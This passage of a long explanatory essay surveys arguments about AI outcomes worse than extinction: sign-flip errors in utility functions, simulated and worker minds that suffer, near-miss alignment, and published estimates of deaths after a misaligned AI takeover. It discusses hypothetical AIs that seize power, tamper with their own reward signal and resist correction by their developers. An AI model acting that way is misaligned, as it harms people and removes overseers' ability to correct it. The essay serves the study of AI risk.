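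This is hard to avoid, as the numbers from the paper example show. Let p be the probability that the successor's sign flips. If the successor has W, a flip leads to a universe of paper, which the present AI scores at −200. Without W, a flip leads to torment, which the present AI scores at −100. The present AI therefore prefers the successor without W, by 100p. A flipped AI will pursue the decoy only if the decoy ranks below torment, but that ranking also makes a working AI prefer a successor that risks torment.

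Yudkowsky then considers a further patch, in which W refers to a kind of event that people don't care about but that would otherwise happen at least once in the history of the universe. The AI then has a reason to keep W, since a successor without it would let those events happen. In the example, it keeps W if the events it expects to prevent count for more than 100p. The weights would have to be chosen carefully so that the AI puts a small effort into preventing these events without neglecting V.

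Baumann agrees that a modified agent might delete its decoy, and adds that it might protect the decoy with a second decoy. But he doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. The agent could care intrinsically about keeping its utility function as it is, although he admits that it's unclear how to implement this, and that there may be good reasons, which nobody has thought of yet, to change a utility function. Alternatively, the agent could follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy instead of the best action at each moment. Such an agent would take threats against the decoy seriously if that were the best policy for V, without having W among its goals. That might deal with threats, but it offers no obvious protection against a flipped sign, because the flip would still apply to V.

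Anirandis, a pseudonymous writer who has discussed sign errors at length, points out that even a permanent decoy W helps only if the error flips the sign of all of U. If only V flips, the AI maximizes −V + W, so it avoids printing the papers and torments everyone.

A proposal from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, which Anirandis quotes, does better on this point. Let X be some trivial feature of the world that the AI can set to 1 or −1, and let G score the world from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An AI that maximizes X × G sets X to 1 and makes the best world it can, and one that minimizes X × G sets X to −1 and makes the same world. If only G changes sign, the AI can still compensate by choosing the other value of X. But if an error replaced G with 1 − G, the worst world would score 1, and the AI would aim for it.

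### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky prefers what he calls a deeper solution than the decoy. He thinks developers should build the first powerful AIs for limited tasks and never give them a full representation of human values, least of all the parts that identify things people dislike more than death. Such an AI would avoid large effects of any kind on the world, except those its operators had approved. If the sign of its utility function flipped, it might cause enormous damage, but the function wouldn't pick out any state that people consider worse than paperclips.

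Nobody should therefore give an early AI the goal of learning everything that people value. The AI wouldn't start with V, but its goal would contain enough information to work out V, including its minimum.

An AI that learns from examples labelled by humans might be acceptable if the labellers mark death and anything worse with the same "bad" label. The AI would then learn to avoid all these cases and to describe them to its operators. Yudkowsky concedes that subtler errors might still lead such an AI to the true V, but he thinks even this first step would put it a good deal further from V.

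Two readers objected in comments on his page. One observed that if the AI had to choose between extinction and something worse, it wouldn't care which happened, and that it wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The other doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue, because value is mostly relative. For example, finding out whether someone values being free of pain means comparing it with being in pain.

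The equal label partly meets the second reader's objection. An AI can compare a headache with no headache, and a good life with a dull one, while treating everything from death downwards as a tie. The first reader's objection is harder to meet, because indifference between death and worse outcomes is what makes the design safe if the goal's sign is flipped. That indifference also changes what a threatener would do. Since the AI treats torment as no worse than extinction, the threatener can use whichever is easier to carry out, which is probably extinction.

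An AI limited to approved tasks would also know too little about human values to create the best futures on its own. Yudkowsky recommends this limit for the first generation, so it would delay those futures but not necessarily rule them out.

### How likely is a flipped sign?

Some causes of a flipped sign have ordinary remedies. Tomasik notes that error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and undo changes, would correct bits flipped by cosmic rays. He is slightly more worried about human error, having lost minus signs himself in college physics problems, and suggests sanity checks and having independent teams each specify the utility function. If two teams each independently got the sign wrong one time in a thousand, both would get it wrong one time in a million. The protection would be much weaker if both teams relied on the same faulty software.

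Checks before release don't catch mistakes made afterwards. Anirandis came to think that developers would notice a sign error during training, but still worries about an example from the writer Gwern. In it, a programmer reverses the meaning of a yes-or-no setting in a database but forgets to update some of the programs that read it, so a system that is still learning starts to work against its target.

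The researcher who made the dartboard comparison grants that an AI fully aligned with human goals would be exposed to sign errors and threats in a way other AIs wouldn't. He suspects sign errors are a smaller problem than they seem, at least for the kinds of AI he studies.

An informal estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, has circulated second-hand. It puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. The number seems to come from *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a discussion that Anirandis started in 2020 after reading about a sign error in the training of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One participant had no specific probability in mind beforehand. He guessed in retrospect that he would have said about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and the argument in one reply had since lowered that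 by another factor of ten.

The reply, apparently from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, was that people would switch the system off before it learned enough to stop them. Anirandis recalls asking Shah about the subject. He estimated a less than one in a million chance that an AI trained from scratch on the reverse of the intended objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. He thought it would most likely fail to learn, as had happened many times when he made this mistake himself. His estimate would have been even lower if he weren't wary of very small probabilities.

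Shah's number is about extinction caused by one kind of system, while Kokotajlo's is about any bug that leads to a fate worse than death, so the two are not directly comparable.

They also disagreed about how to act on such probabilities. Shah thought that acting on a one-in-a-million risk, when someone chose that number only because they were uncomfortable giving a smaller one, resembles giving in to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger extracts money by threatening an astronomical harm that almost certainly won't happen. The other participant replied that he based his own probability on a bug that had already occurred at a major AI company, and that preventing it through more careful programming would take little effort. Shah answered that raising the issue with machine-learning researchers would mainly make them think that concern about AI risk is crazy. He thought this harm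 would outweigh the benefit even if the risk really were 1 in 30,000.

### Where the minus sign would have to be

Another participant in the thread pointed out that a sign error can do this much harm only if the AI has a correct description of what people value and enough skill to act on it. Otherwise, it just uses people as fuel and building material.

Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that stores V in one place and has a separate, highly capable planner that follows V literally. Shah seriously doubted that anyone will build AI by slotting a goal into a finished system like this. If they did, he thought the main worry should be whether they could specify the right goal at all, with sign errors being only a special case of failing to do so.

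Current systems develop their goals and abilities together during training, in the same billions of numbers, so afterwards there may be no single plus or minus sign for an error to flip. The score used to reward or penalize behaviour during training does have such a sign. Reversing it at the start should produce a system that learns nothing or is visibly bad. A reversal late in training, or in a system that keeps learning after release, is harder to dismiss because the system already has abilities it could use for the wrong goal.

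Training also makes Yudkowsky's preferred answer harder to carry out. He wants an AI that lacks the information needed to work out which states people consider worse than death. A system trained on human writing gets that information from scripture, novels and court records, even if its only goal is to make paperclips. That AI could know what people dread without its goal depending on it, so an error would have to create the dependence. In an AI that maximizes V, the dependence already exists and an error only has to reverse it. The AI that cares about people is still closer to the worst outcome, but the difference is less clear than a single minus sign, and it's hard to say how large it is.

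A threatener needs to know only that an AI will give something up to prevent harm to people, and can learn that by watching what the AI does, so threats don't depend on how the AI stores its goals. The danger from threats depends on how many powerful agents there are, how easily they can make binding threats, and how often the ones that care about people give in.

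## The case that an indifferent AI can also cause vast suffering

Paperclips can't feel anything, but an AI that turned whole galaxies into paperclips would also have to build factories, spacecraft, computers and the software that runs them. In *Suffering focused AI safety*, Lukas Gloor argues that some of this machinery might suffer, and that an AI with no objection to suffering would create it for even the slightest benefit to its goal. Evolution has produced many minds that feel, which he takes as weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also give it the capacity to suffer. If he is right, some of the futures an indifferent AI could create are much worse than a future in which nothing can feel.

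### Simulated people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the term *mind crime* for cases in which an AI's own thinking does moral harm, for example because the AI contains beings who suffer. *Superintelligence 12*, written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes the standard case, in which an AI creates simulated humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them.

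An AI that makes paperclips has good reason to study psychology as long as people can switch it off. Modelling minds also helps with everyday problems. According to *Mindcrime*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, even reading the directions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant.

Once people are gone, the AI might still want to know how common aliens are and how they are likely to behave. To find out, it could simulate the evolution of life on many planets, and Sotala and Gloor point out that this could repeat the suffering of wild animals in Earth's history. The AI could edit out the starvation and disease, but according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, it might leave them in to keep the simulation accurate or to save effort.

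This can happen only if a detailed simulation is the most efficient way to get an answer and is detailed enough for the simulated creature to feel. The Arbital page gives a reason to doubt the first condition. An AI that understands human minds well might never simulate a whole person, because it could work with probabilities over the traits a person might have. An insurer can similarly predict how many drivers will crash next year without imagining any particular driver. Still, an efficient model might contain enough of what goes on in a person to be conscious, even if its experience were unlike that of the person it represents.

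Hardware would also limit the simulations an AI could run. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate that planet's physics exactly, so an AI with billions of planets could run at most billions of exact copies. To run more, it would have to simplify. Ecologists already get reasonable results from very rough models of ecosystems, and an AI could model most of a planet the same way, keeping fine detail only where it affects the answer. But if the AI wants to predict what the inhabitants will do, it may have to simulate them in much of that detail. Tomasik also mentions Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, the idea that some systems can be predicted only by running them step by step. If brains are like that, rough models of them will often give wrong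 answers.

In the comments on the Arbital page, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that the problem looks easy to avoid. He argues that an AI trying to do what people would approve of would soon realize that they don't want it to simulate them in full, and that even a primitive understanding of their views would rule out the worst offences. Yudkowsky replies that the AI may be unable to work out which computations are people without running some of them. Even if Christiano is right, his solution depends on the AI caring what people would say, so it wouldn't restrain an indifferent optimizer, which could know that its simulations suffer and keep running them.

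The AI could also run more than one model of each person. A thousand versions of each of 8 billion people would be 8 trillion models. It might also consider many redesigns of itself, each detailed enough to be conscious, and delete the ones it rejected. According to Arbital, mind crime on this scale could be orders of magnitude worse than all human tragedy to date, even if humanity survived and kept its long-term future.

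### Workers that suffer

An AI spread across many planets would need robots and programs that can act on their own. Pain steers animals away from damage, and Sotala and Gloor think evolution's use of it suggests it might be the simplest way to do this. Gloor is more cautious in his own paper, where he says it is unclear whether such workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered. Evolution could only modify the animals it already had, but an AI could design a worker from scratch, so pain may be a clumsy solution for the AI even if it was the simplest one for evolution.

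Tomasik finds it plausible that robots would feel something like stress or fear if they used roughly the same algorithms as animals to get around and avoid danger. A well-designed robot would differ from animals in sacrificing itself without hesitation, and the AI might switch off its pain whenever pain got in the way. The robot might then suffer from failure instead. Losing its head in battle might be extremely distressing even if it didn't hurt, because the robot could no longer do its work.

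These workers might have little happiness to offset their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's 1998 hypothesis that negative and positive emotions serve different functions. Fear and disgust each prompt a fairly specific response, such as running away. Joy prompts play and exploration, through which an animal gradually builds skills and friendships. An AI that issues its workers with orders and equipment has little use for their friendships, so it might give them the negative emotions and leave out most of the positive ones. In the toy model, their quality of life, q, would then be below zero even if they suffered only occasionally.

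On the other hand, most of a paperclip factory may not need minds at all. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that human consciousness is associated with new tasks that need attention, while an experienced driver on a familiar road can rely on unconscious processing, so a superintelligence that had mastered everything might have little use for consciousness. Tomasik has reservations about part of her argument but broadly agrees. Once the factories are running, simple machines could follow a fixed process, with few accidents and no hunger or predators. There would still be a few intelligent supervisors and at least a few planets' worth of computing for science and strategy.

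### Which computations can feel

If only living brains can feel, nearly all of these futures contain no suffering. If programs can feel too, the amount of suffering depends heavily on which ones can. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed that suffering requires a particular kind of self-model. If he is right, an AI would seldom create suffering by accident. But if very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI indifferent to suffering could produce an enormous amount of it.

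Consciousness might also occur without suffering. The Arbital page describes a hypothetical case in which the most efficient program for allocating a computer's memory is self-aware but feels no pleasure or pain. The AI would create and delete such beings all the time. Many people would object to that, but it would not make the outcome better or worse if only happy and miserable lives count.

Yudkowsky has proposed a partial test that would sort programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know". Even this looks very hard to build. For example, the test couldn't classify every simulation of gravity as "definitely not a person", because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could in principle encode a computer running a person.

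The Center on Long-Term Risk guide says that if it is very easy to design digital workers that don't suffer, an s-risk from this cause is unlikely by default. That is true if the builders would accept a small loss of efficiency to avoid suffering. An indifferent optimizer wouldn't accept any loss, so it would choose the painless design only if that design were at least as efficient as the painful one. If the two were equally efficient, it would have no reason to prefer either.

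Doubt about whether programs can feel lowers the expected suffering without necessarily making it small. Suppose an AI builds 10^20 workers, a hundred-thousandth of the number of minds that a single star might support. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that they can feel, and that if they can, their q is −0.1. The expected value is

0.1 × 10^20 × (−0.1) = −10^18,

which is more than a hundred million times worse than 8 billion people living the worst lives possible. All three inputs are invented, and if the chance that such programs can feel is really one in a trillion, the total shrinks to −10^7, the equivalent of 10 million people living the worst lives possible.

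### People and animals kept for use

An AI could also keep minds that already exist. It would have reason to keep humans only if they could do something it needs with fewer resources than any substitute. That might be true for a while after a takeover, when people are still needed to run the power stations, but it is hard to see how it would last once the AI had good robots. People might remain useful for longer as research subjects, as laboratory animals are today, or as hostages for threatening another AI that cares about them.

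Digital copies of human brains are better candidates for permanent work, because they run on the same hardware as other software. Bostrom considers a world in which most minds are such copies and work constantly. He points out that nobody can be sure happy minds would be the most productive; anxious ones might get more done. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor answer that his argument relies on productivity and well-being happening to coincide.

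Farmed animals show how indifference can cause vast suffering. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, or nine to ten for every human alive at the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide gives a figure of about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020. Hardly any of the people who raise or eat these animals want them to suffer. Sotala and Gloor cite an essay in which Ben West describes people as "not evil, just lazy" and says that factory farming is widespread because it is the most efficient way to produce meat.

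People also shape the lives of pets, sometimes for the worse, as when they bred pugs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. But a pet owner wants the animal itself, and most would not accept a machine that did the same things. Someone who wants a cheap chicken sandwich might well accept meat grown from cells. West thinks that if such meat became more efficient to produce than farmed meat, the desire for efficiency could end the suffering. By the definition in the first section, the pet owner's goal refers to animals, while the sandwich buyer's doesn't, since it could be fulfilled with no chickens in the world. Yet there are far more farmed chickens than pet dogs, and their lives are mostly worse. Chickens appear in hardly anyone's final goals, but their usefulness was enough to bring them into existence and determine how they live.

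The comparison with chickens may overstate the risk, because farmers had no way to remove the birds' capacity for pain, whereas an AI might be able to design a substitute that feels nothing. But it may also understate the risk, because people feel some sympathy for chickens and many campaign for better conditions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala says that if an AI without empathy found suffering workers the most effective, there would be no similar effort to reduce their suffering.

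### When suffering stops being worth the resources

Causing instrumental suffering takes resources that the AI could use for something else. Suppose a paperclip maximizer controls 1,000 planets and can use each for either factories or research that involves suffering. The first planet of research raises the output of every factory by 10%, the second by another 1%, and the third by another 0.05%.

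| Planets used for research | Total output, in planets' worth of paperclips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 999 × 1.10 = 1,098.9 |
| 2 | 998 × 1.10 × 1.01 = 1,108.8 |
| 3 | 997 × 1.10 × 1.01 × 1.0005 = 1,108.2 |

The AI stops at two planets because a third would reduce the total number of paperclips. It ends the simulations once nothing left to learn is worth giving up a factory for.

Gloor's reply concerns AIs whose goals are easy to satisfy. His example, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is a "paperclip protector" that cares only about keeping a single paperclip safe. It has no use for factories, so devoting a planet to research takes nothing away from its goal. If a third planet lowers the chance of losing the paperclip by one in a trillion, the AI will use it, and the same goes for the remaining 997. Bostrom makes the related point that an AI that only has to make ten paperclips can always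 gain something by becoming more certain that there are ten.

An AI that cares only about its own reward signal would be in much the same position. It might put off tampering with the signal until it had taken control, and then colonize other galaxies for protection and research. Gloor thinks that AIs trained purely by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as it can, may be especially prone to this. He advises steering uncontrolled AI away from the protector type. Most people would expect the opposite advice, since an AI that wants one paperclip sounds much safer than one that wants as many as possible.

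The reply shows that a protector would have the resources to cause a great deal of suffering, but it would also need a reason to do so. Counting paperclips repeatedly doesn't require sentient beings. Simulating hostile aliens might, if the AI thinks aliens could threaten the paperclip, but at some point building thicker armour may protect it better. Gloor adds that protectors may be easier to bargain with, so they might make paperclips for a maximizer in return for some benefit, which would give their spare planets a competing use.

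### Is the paperclip machine worse than a flawed imitation of people?

In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik leaves open whether a near miss or a paperclip machine would cause more suffering. One reason is that a paperclip machine would simulate agonies such as being eaten alive if that were useful, whereas even a flawed imitation of human values might rule this out.

His earlier essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk compares how much suffering might result from a typical uncontrolled AI and from one inspired by human values. He estimates suffering in arbitrary units, leaves out happiness, and adds up his entries to get the totals. He calls the numbers made up and says they have huge error bars.

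| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and other subprocesses | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would think crazy | −10 | |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake, such as violent games | | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | | −3.2 |
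| Unforeseen ways to make the universe bigger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The totals are too close to support any ranking, and they depend heavily on the most speculative rows. Without the two rows for unforeseen discoveries, the uncontrolled AI scores −110 and the human-inspired one −208.2. Almost half of the human-inspired score comes from simulations that people would enjoy or value, perhaps without noticing who suffers in them. Satisfying human values also takes continual computing, whereas a paperclip needs none once it is made. The estimates don't show which future is better overall, because they leave out happiness, nearly all of which would be on the human-inspired side.

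A goal that refers to people also doesn't protect anyone it leaves out. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI that cares only about humans could be as indifferent to its suffering workers as the paperclip machine. Even an AI that values all happiness and opposes all suffering might use such workers if it was in a hurry. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives, and an AI that took this literally might not wait for a painless design. Gloor thinks that if the AI was willing to cooperate with people who put more weight on suffering, it could perhaps avoid most of this suffering by giving up no more than 15% of the happy simulations it would otherwise run.

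### The containment claim, restated

In the original proof of containment, an indifferent optimizer leaves no people, so total human welfare, W, is 0. The proof can't be extended to all minds, because suffering workers would make W negative. The version for humans also has a gap, because if a simulated human is a human, a paperclip machine can kill everyone on Earth and still run trillions of people on its computers.

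A weaker version survives. Suppose an AI controls resources R, and the most misery that one unit of resources can produce is m. The worst future within its reach has W = −mR. An indifferent AI puts only a share s of its resources into minds that suffer, and it designs those minds to be useful, so they produce only a fraction k of the possible misery. The result, ignoring any happiness, is

W = −s × k × m × R.

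With s = 0.002, as for the maximizer with two research planets, and k = 0.05, the suffering is one ten-thousandth of the worst possible. To reach the worst, s and k would both have to be 1, meaning that all the AI's resources went into minds in the greatest possible agony. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that were also the best way to make or protect paperclips. The same reasoning applies to the greatest possible happiness.

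Containment can therefore be restated as the claim that, barring a coincidence, an AI will bring about the best or worst total welfare within its reach only if someone has goals about how well minds fare. That someone is usually the AI itself, but it can be the victim of a threat.

This gives up the special place of humans, since the goal could equally be about cows or digital minds. It also gives up the score of zero for the paperclip machine, and with it most of what the original claim implied about futures between the extremes. If the worst possible total is −10^25, one ten-thousandth of it is −10^21, which is hundreds of billions of times worse than the −3 billion scored by the AI that sedated 10 billion people to collect their approval. Anyone who prefers the paperclips to the risk of an AI that gets people wrong can't assume that the paperclips come without suffering.

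## The case that flawed concern for people is rare or mostly harmless

Those who fear near misses assume that a badly aimed AI would fairly often end up with a distorted concern for people, and that the distortion would hurt them. Some writers reject the first assumption because they think an AI that fails to share human values will nearly always have goals that don't involve people, so everyone dies. Others reject the second because they think an AI with even a faint concern for people would leave them alive and reasonably well, since sparing them would take almost none of its resources.

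Either view would reassure someone worried about the worst outcomes, but the two contradict each other, because people hardly ever survive a failure of alignment on the first view and often do on the second.

### Why a faulty goal might lose track of people

*Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* is a post about whether a civilization that avoids extinction will end up in a utopia or a dystopia. One commenter predicts that the default outcome, short of extinction, is a single dominant AI that narrowly misses alignment and creates large amounts of suffering. The commenter assumes that narrowly missing the best outcome is much worse than missing it by a lot.

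A sceptic answers that attempts at alignment typically fail in one of two ways, and neither leaves any people. In the first, the AI pursues a stand-in for what its builders wanted. For example, they want it to get a human to press a reward button by satisfying requests, but it learns to make the reward signal turn on. "Person" is a fairly complicated concept, so a stand-in that matched it well enough during training will probably stop matching it once the AI has more options. In the second, an unintended optimizing process arises inside the AI and takes control. Its goals are probably completely alien, so they don't involve people either.

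The sceptic allows one exception. An AI might suspect that it is in a simulation and act on what it thinks the simulators want. If the simulators were an evolved species, their values might involve concepts that matter to humans. The sceptic thinks this unlikely, and adds that such a future could as easily be good as bad.

Another commenter reaches a similar conclusion by considering competition between AIs. In a ruthless struggle for resources, keeping humans around is a handicap, so most futures that would have been dystopias soon end in human extinction instead. Humans survive only if the AIs are under some constraint that protects people, perhaps a broken one, and that constraint then determines what human lives are like.

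The complexity of "person" is a stronger argument when someone writes the goal by hand than when an AI learns it from human text and feedback, which are full of references to people. The argument also doesn't fully support the sceptic's case, because a goal can fail to specify people and still require beings that feel, like the approving creatures in *AI 2027*.

### What survival would be evidence of

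The pessimist points out that both of the sceptic's failures end in extinction, but the prediction was about futures in which people survive. The sceptic replies with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Here the evidence is that people are still alive.

Let *a* be the probability that alignment succeeds and *s* the probability that people survive if it fails. Assume that people always survive an aligned AI. (The AI that lovingly puts humanity down would be an exception if it counted as aligned.) The share of surviving worlds in which the AI is misaligned is then

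(1 − a)s / (a + (1 − a)s).

The sceptic thinks *s* is far below 1 and *a* is "not that low", which makes the share small. Neither commenter gives figures, so those below are illustrative.

| Alignment succeeds | People survive a failure | Misaligned share of surviving worlds | Misaligned worlds with people, as a share of all worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 64% | 18% |
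| 1% | 5% | 83% | 5% |
| 1% | 20% | 95% | 20% |

The formula is sound, but it can give almost any answer, depending on the inputs. If alignment has a 10% chance of succeeding, the sceptic is right as long as people survive fewer than one in nine failures. If it has a 1% chance, that threshold falls to one in 99.

The pessimist expects the outcomes in the lower rows because they see alignment as a tiny target surrounded by near misses. In a near miss, people have done enough to stay alive but are locked out of some important part of what they value, and missing one or two such parts is enough to make life bad. According to a closing reply, the disagreement comes from two beliefs, that full alignment is extremely unlikely and that there is plenty of room for partial failures that don't kill everyone.

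Between the first and third rows of the table, the misaligned share of surviving worlds rises from 31% to 83%, but the chance of living under a misaligned AI hardly changes. Nearly all of the rise comes from good futures becoming less likely. So someone can accept the pessimist's claim about surviving worlds because they think alignment will probably fail, even if they think near misses are no more common than the sceptic believes.

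The share also combines misaligned worlds of very different quality. If people's lives are worse than not existing in half of them, a good aligned future (10%) is more than four times as likely as a bad survival (about 2%) in the first row. In the last row, the bad survival (about 10%) is ten times as likely as the good future (1%).

### How small a target is a near miss?

Yudkowsky and Soares remark that the engineers of the AI that lacks only a desire for novelty could almost surely have stopped it in time. This is a reason to expect *s* to be low, at least for very near misses. On this account, a near miss requires a team whose skill falls within a narrow range. A less skilled team builds an AI that has no use for people, while a more skilled team either gets the goal right or catches the mistake in time.

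How narrow the band is depends on whether giving an AI the right goal and keeping it open to correction are the same skill. In a footnote to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest they aren't, describing an AI's willingness to let people modify it as a separate and more important part of the problem, and one that looks difficult to maintain as the AI becomes more capable. A team could therefore be good at conveying values and bad at keeping the ability to revise them. It could also be able to stop but not do so because it was racing a rival. The remark applies much better to a patient team than to a hurried one.

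Their second argument is that a humanlike preference probably wouldn't last. Even if a young AI somehow came to want "free people getting what they want", they mostly wouldn't expect that preference to survive once the AI began to reflect on itself and modify itself. Many would-be near misses would then become ordinary extinctions. They offer this only as a guess about how a mind unlike any existing one would revise its goals. On the same page, they warn that barely missing the target would probably be catastrophic.

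Near misses are fairly common when one person passes a goal to another. In his Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik imagines an animal advocate, Anthony, who persuades Briana to care about animal suffering. Briana notices how much animals suffer in the wild and campaigns to eliminate wild habitats, which horrifies Anthony. He would not have objected if she had taken up stamp collecting instead. Tomasik takes such cases as a sign that the risk isn't pure speculation and might arise even without one AI in sole control.

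But Briana adopts most of Anthony's concern because she has the same kind of brain as he does. The sceptic and the pessimist disagree about whether an AI would adopt as much of it. Tomasik thinks this similarity between human brains also protects people, since basic human instincts seem likely to prevent the very worst kinds of drift in values, and an AI might lack those instincts.

Even if near misses are rare, the worst of them might not be rare enough to ignore. Tomasik supposes that the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Giving an AI a concern for suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, while a flip in the sign of that concern would produce all the suffering possible. If the chance of a flip is above one in a million, the concern causes more suffering than it prevents on average. The informal estimate of 1 in 30,000 for a bug that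 leads to a fate worse than death is about 33 times that threshold. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether it holds in practice. It also counts only suffering, not any happiness that an AI with human values would create.

### A trillionth part of kindness

The second view starts from the resources needed to keep people alive. Paul Christiano set it out in an online exchange with Soares, who had written a post arguing that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy it.

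Christiano accepts that rapid industrial growth could wreck the human habitat. But he guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. He puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, far less than most human societies would spend on preserving nature, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or showing respect to gods they were fairly sure didn't exist.

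Christiano argues that an AI would gain so little from people's atoms that almost any preference about people would outweigh it. Whether they live then depends on whether the AI cares about them at all, positively or negatively, and he thinks there are many plausible ways to care a little about the civilization that created you. Minds seem to form preferences through a messy process, and he knows of no realistic account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that the AI wouldn't care even a little.

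An AI might also spare people because someone else wanted it to. Aliens might offer it resources in exchange for them. Or humans in some other world, where alignment succeeded, might run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have conquered the Earth, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind, since kindness would use so few of its resources. Philosophers call this kind of bargain *acausal trade*, because the parties never communicate and each acts on a prediction of the other. One reply is that anyone with enough resources to make such offers could use them for countless other things, and has no particular reason to choose humans.

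Christiano still thinks billions of deaths are about 50% likely if AI takes over. His leading reason is war between AIs, in which a few days' head start could decide who gets most of the universe. An AI too weak to be secure might also kill people to remove a threat. He thinks an AI could also use people as material because it doesn't care about them at all, but he considers this textbook case less likely than the other two.

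Soares answers that his post was only about an AI that *is* indifferent. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of them, which he doesn't count as people surviving. So he and Christiano disagree partly about how common slight concern is and partly about what would be left of people after the AI acted on it.

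### A trillionth part of cruelty

Another participant asks why an AI that devotes a trillionth of its motivation to protecting weak agents couldn't also devote a trillionth to something worse, such as enjoying the suffering of enemies or having arbitrary power over others. Humans have those preferences too. The participant worries that people who hear "50% chance of death" will imagine the other 50% as a small utopia, where everyone alive today gets a long and happy life.

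Christiano grants that an AI might well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was arguing only against the idea that it would be indifferent to them. But he thinks AI training creates far less pressure towards spite than human evolution did, because it's hard to see what an AI in training would gain from being spiteful. If it learns to make threats, it will probably do so as a tactic rather than from a desire to harm. The critic suggests that spite might still arise if developers train AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or try to instil a sense of fairness or justice, which in humans is often mixed with a wish to punish.

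Christiano's answer applies less well to the love of power than to spite. A tendency to gain control over other agents could easily be useful in training, and an AI might come to value that control for its own sake.

Kindness is plausible because sparing 8 billion people would take few of an AI's resources, but tormenting them would take hardly more. The small amount needed makes an AI more likely to act on whatever preferences about people it has, so Christiano's argument also depends on kind preferences being much more common than cruel ones. In the toy model, suppose that kindness gives 8 billion people a quality of life of q = 0.5, for a total of +4 billion, and that cruelty gives them q = −1, for a total of −8 billion. The expected total is positive if kindness is more than twice as likely as cruelty, which isn't a demanding condition if Christiano is right about training.

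The comparison changes if the two preferences differ in scope. The kindness Christiano describes is towards agents who already exist, so an AI can satisfy it by keeping 8 billion people safe. An AI that enjoys power over others could create more people to have power over. If it had 10^20 stars, a trillionth would be 100 million stars, enough for far more victims than there are people today. An AI that preferred to create happy people could also create far more of them, but the argument that kindness takes few resources gives no reason to expect that preference.

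An AI that learned cruelty from humans might conceivably outgrow it. One commenter on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* argues that most bad human values come from mistakes about the world or about moral philosophy, which further reflection should correct. If so, an AI with a flawed copy of human values would tend to fix the flaws. Others in the thread are less hopeful. People often hold on to such mistakes because their standing in a group depends on them, and they might ask their AIs to lock the mistakes in as a show of loyalty. Another commenter asks whether good values might also rest on mistakes. And an AI could understand why humans were once cruel and still like cruelty itself.

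### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt gives numerical estimates for these possibilities in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. Every estimate assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken effectively all power.

He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared slightly or because some other party would reward them for it. In the comments he attributes somewhat more of this to trade than to kindness, and puts the chance of the necessary slight kindness at roughly 50%. He also sees a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or be locked in an industrial race with one another. Or they might never get round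 to it, as human organizations seldom get round to tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work. That leaves

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and suffices. He adds a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, which improves the odds slightly.

From this he guesses that industrial expansion has a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. An active wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, contributes an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the fighting involved in the takeover kills about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing them all. Putting everything together, he arrives at a 25% chance of extinction and, in the other 75% of cases,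 the deaths of about 35% of people:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5.

So about half of the people alive at the time of a takeover would die, on average.

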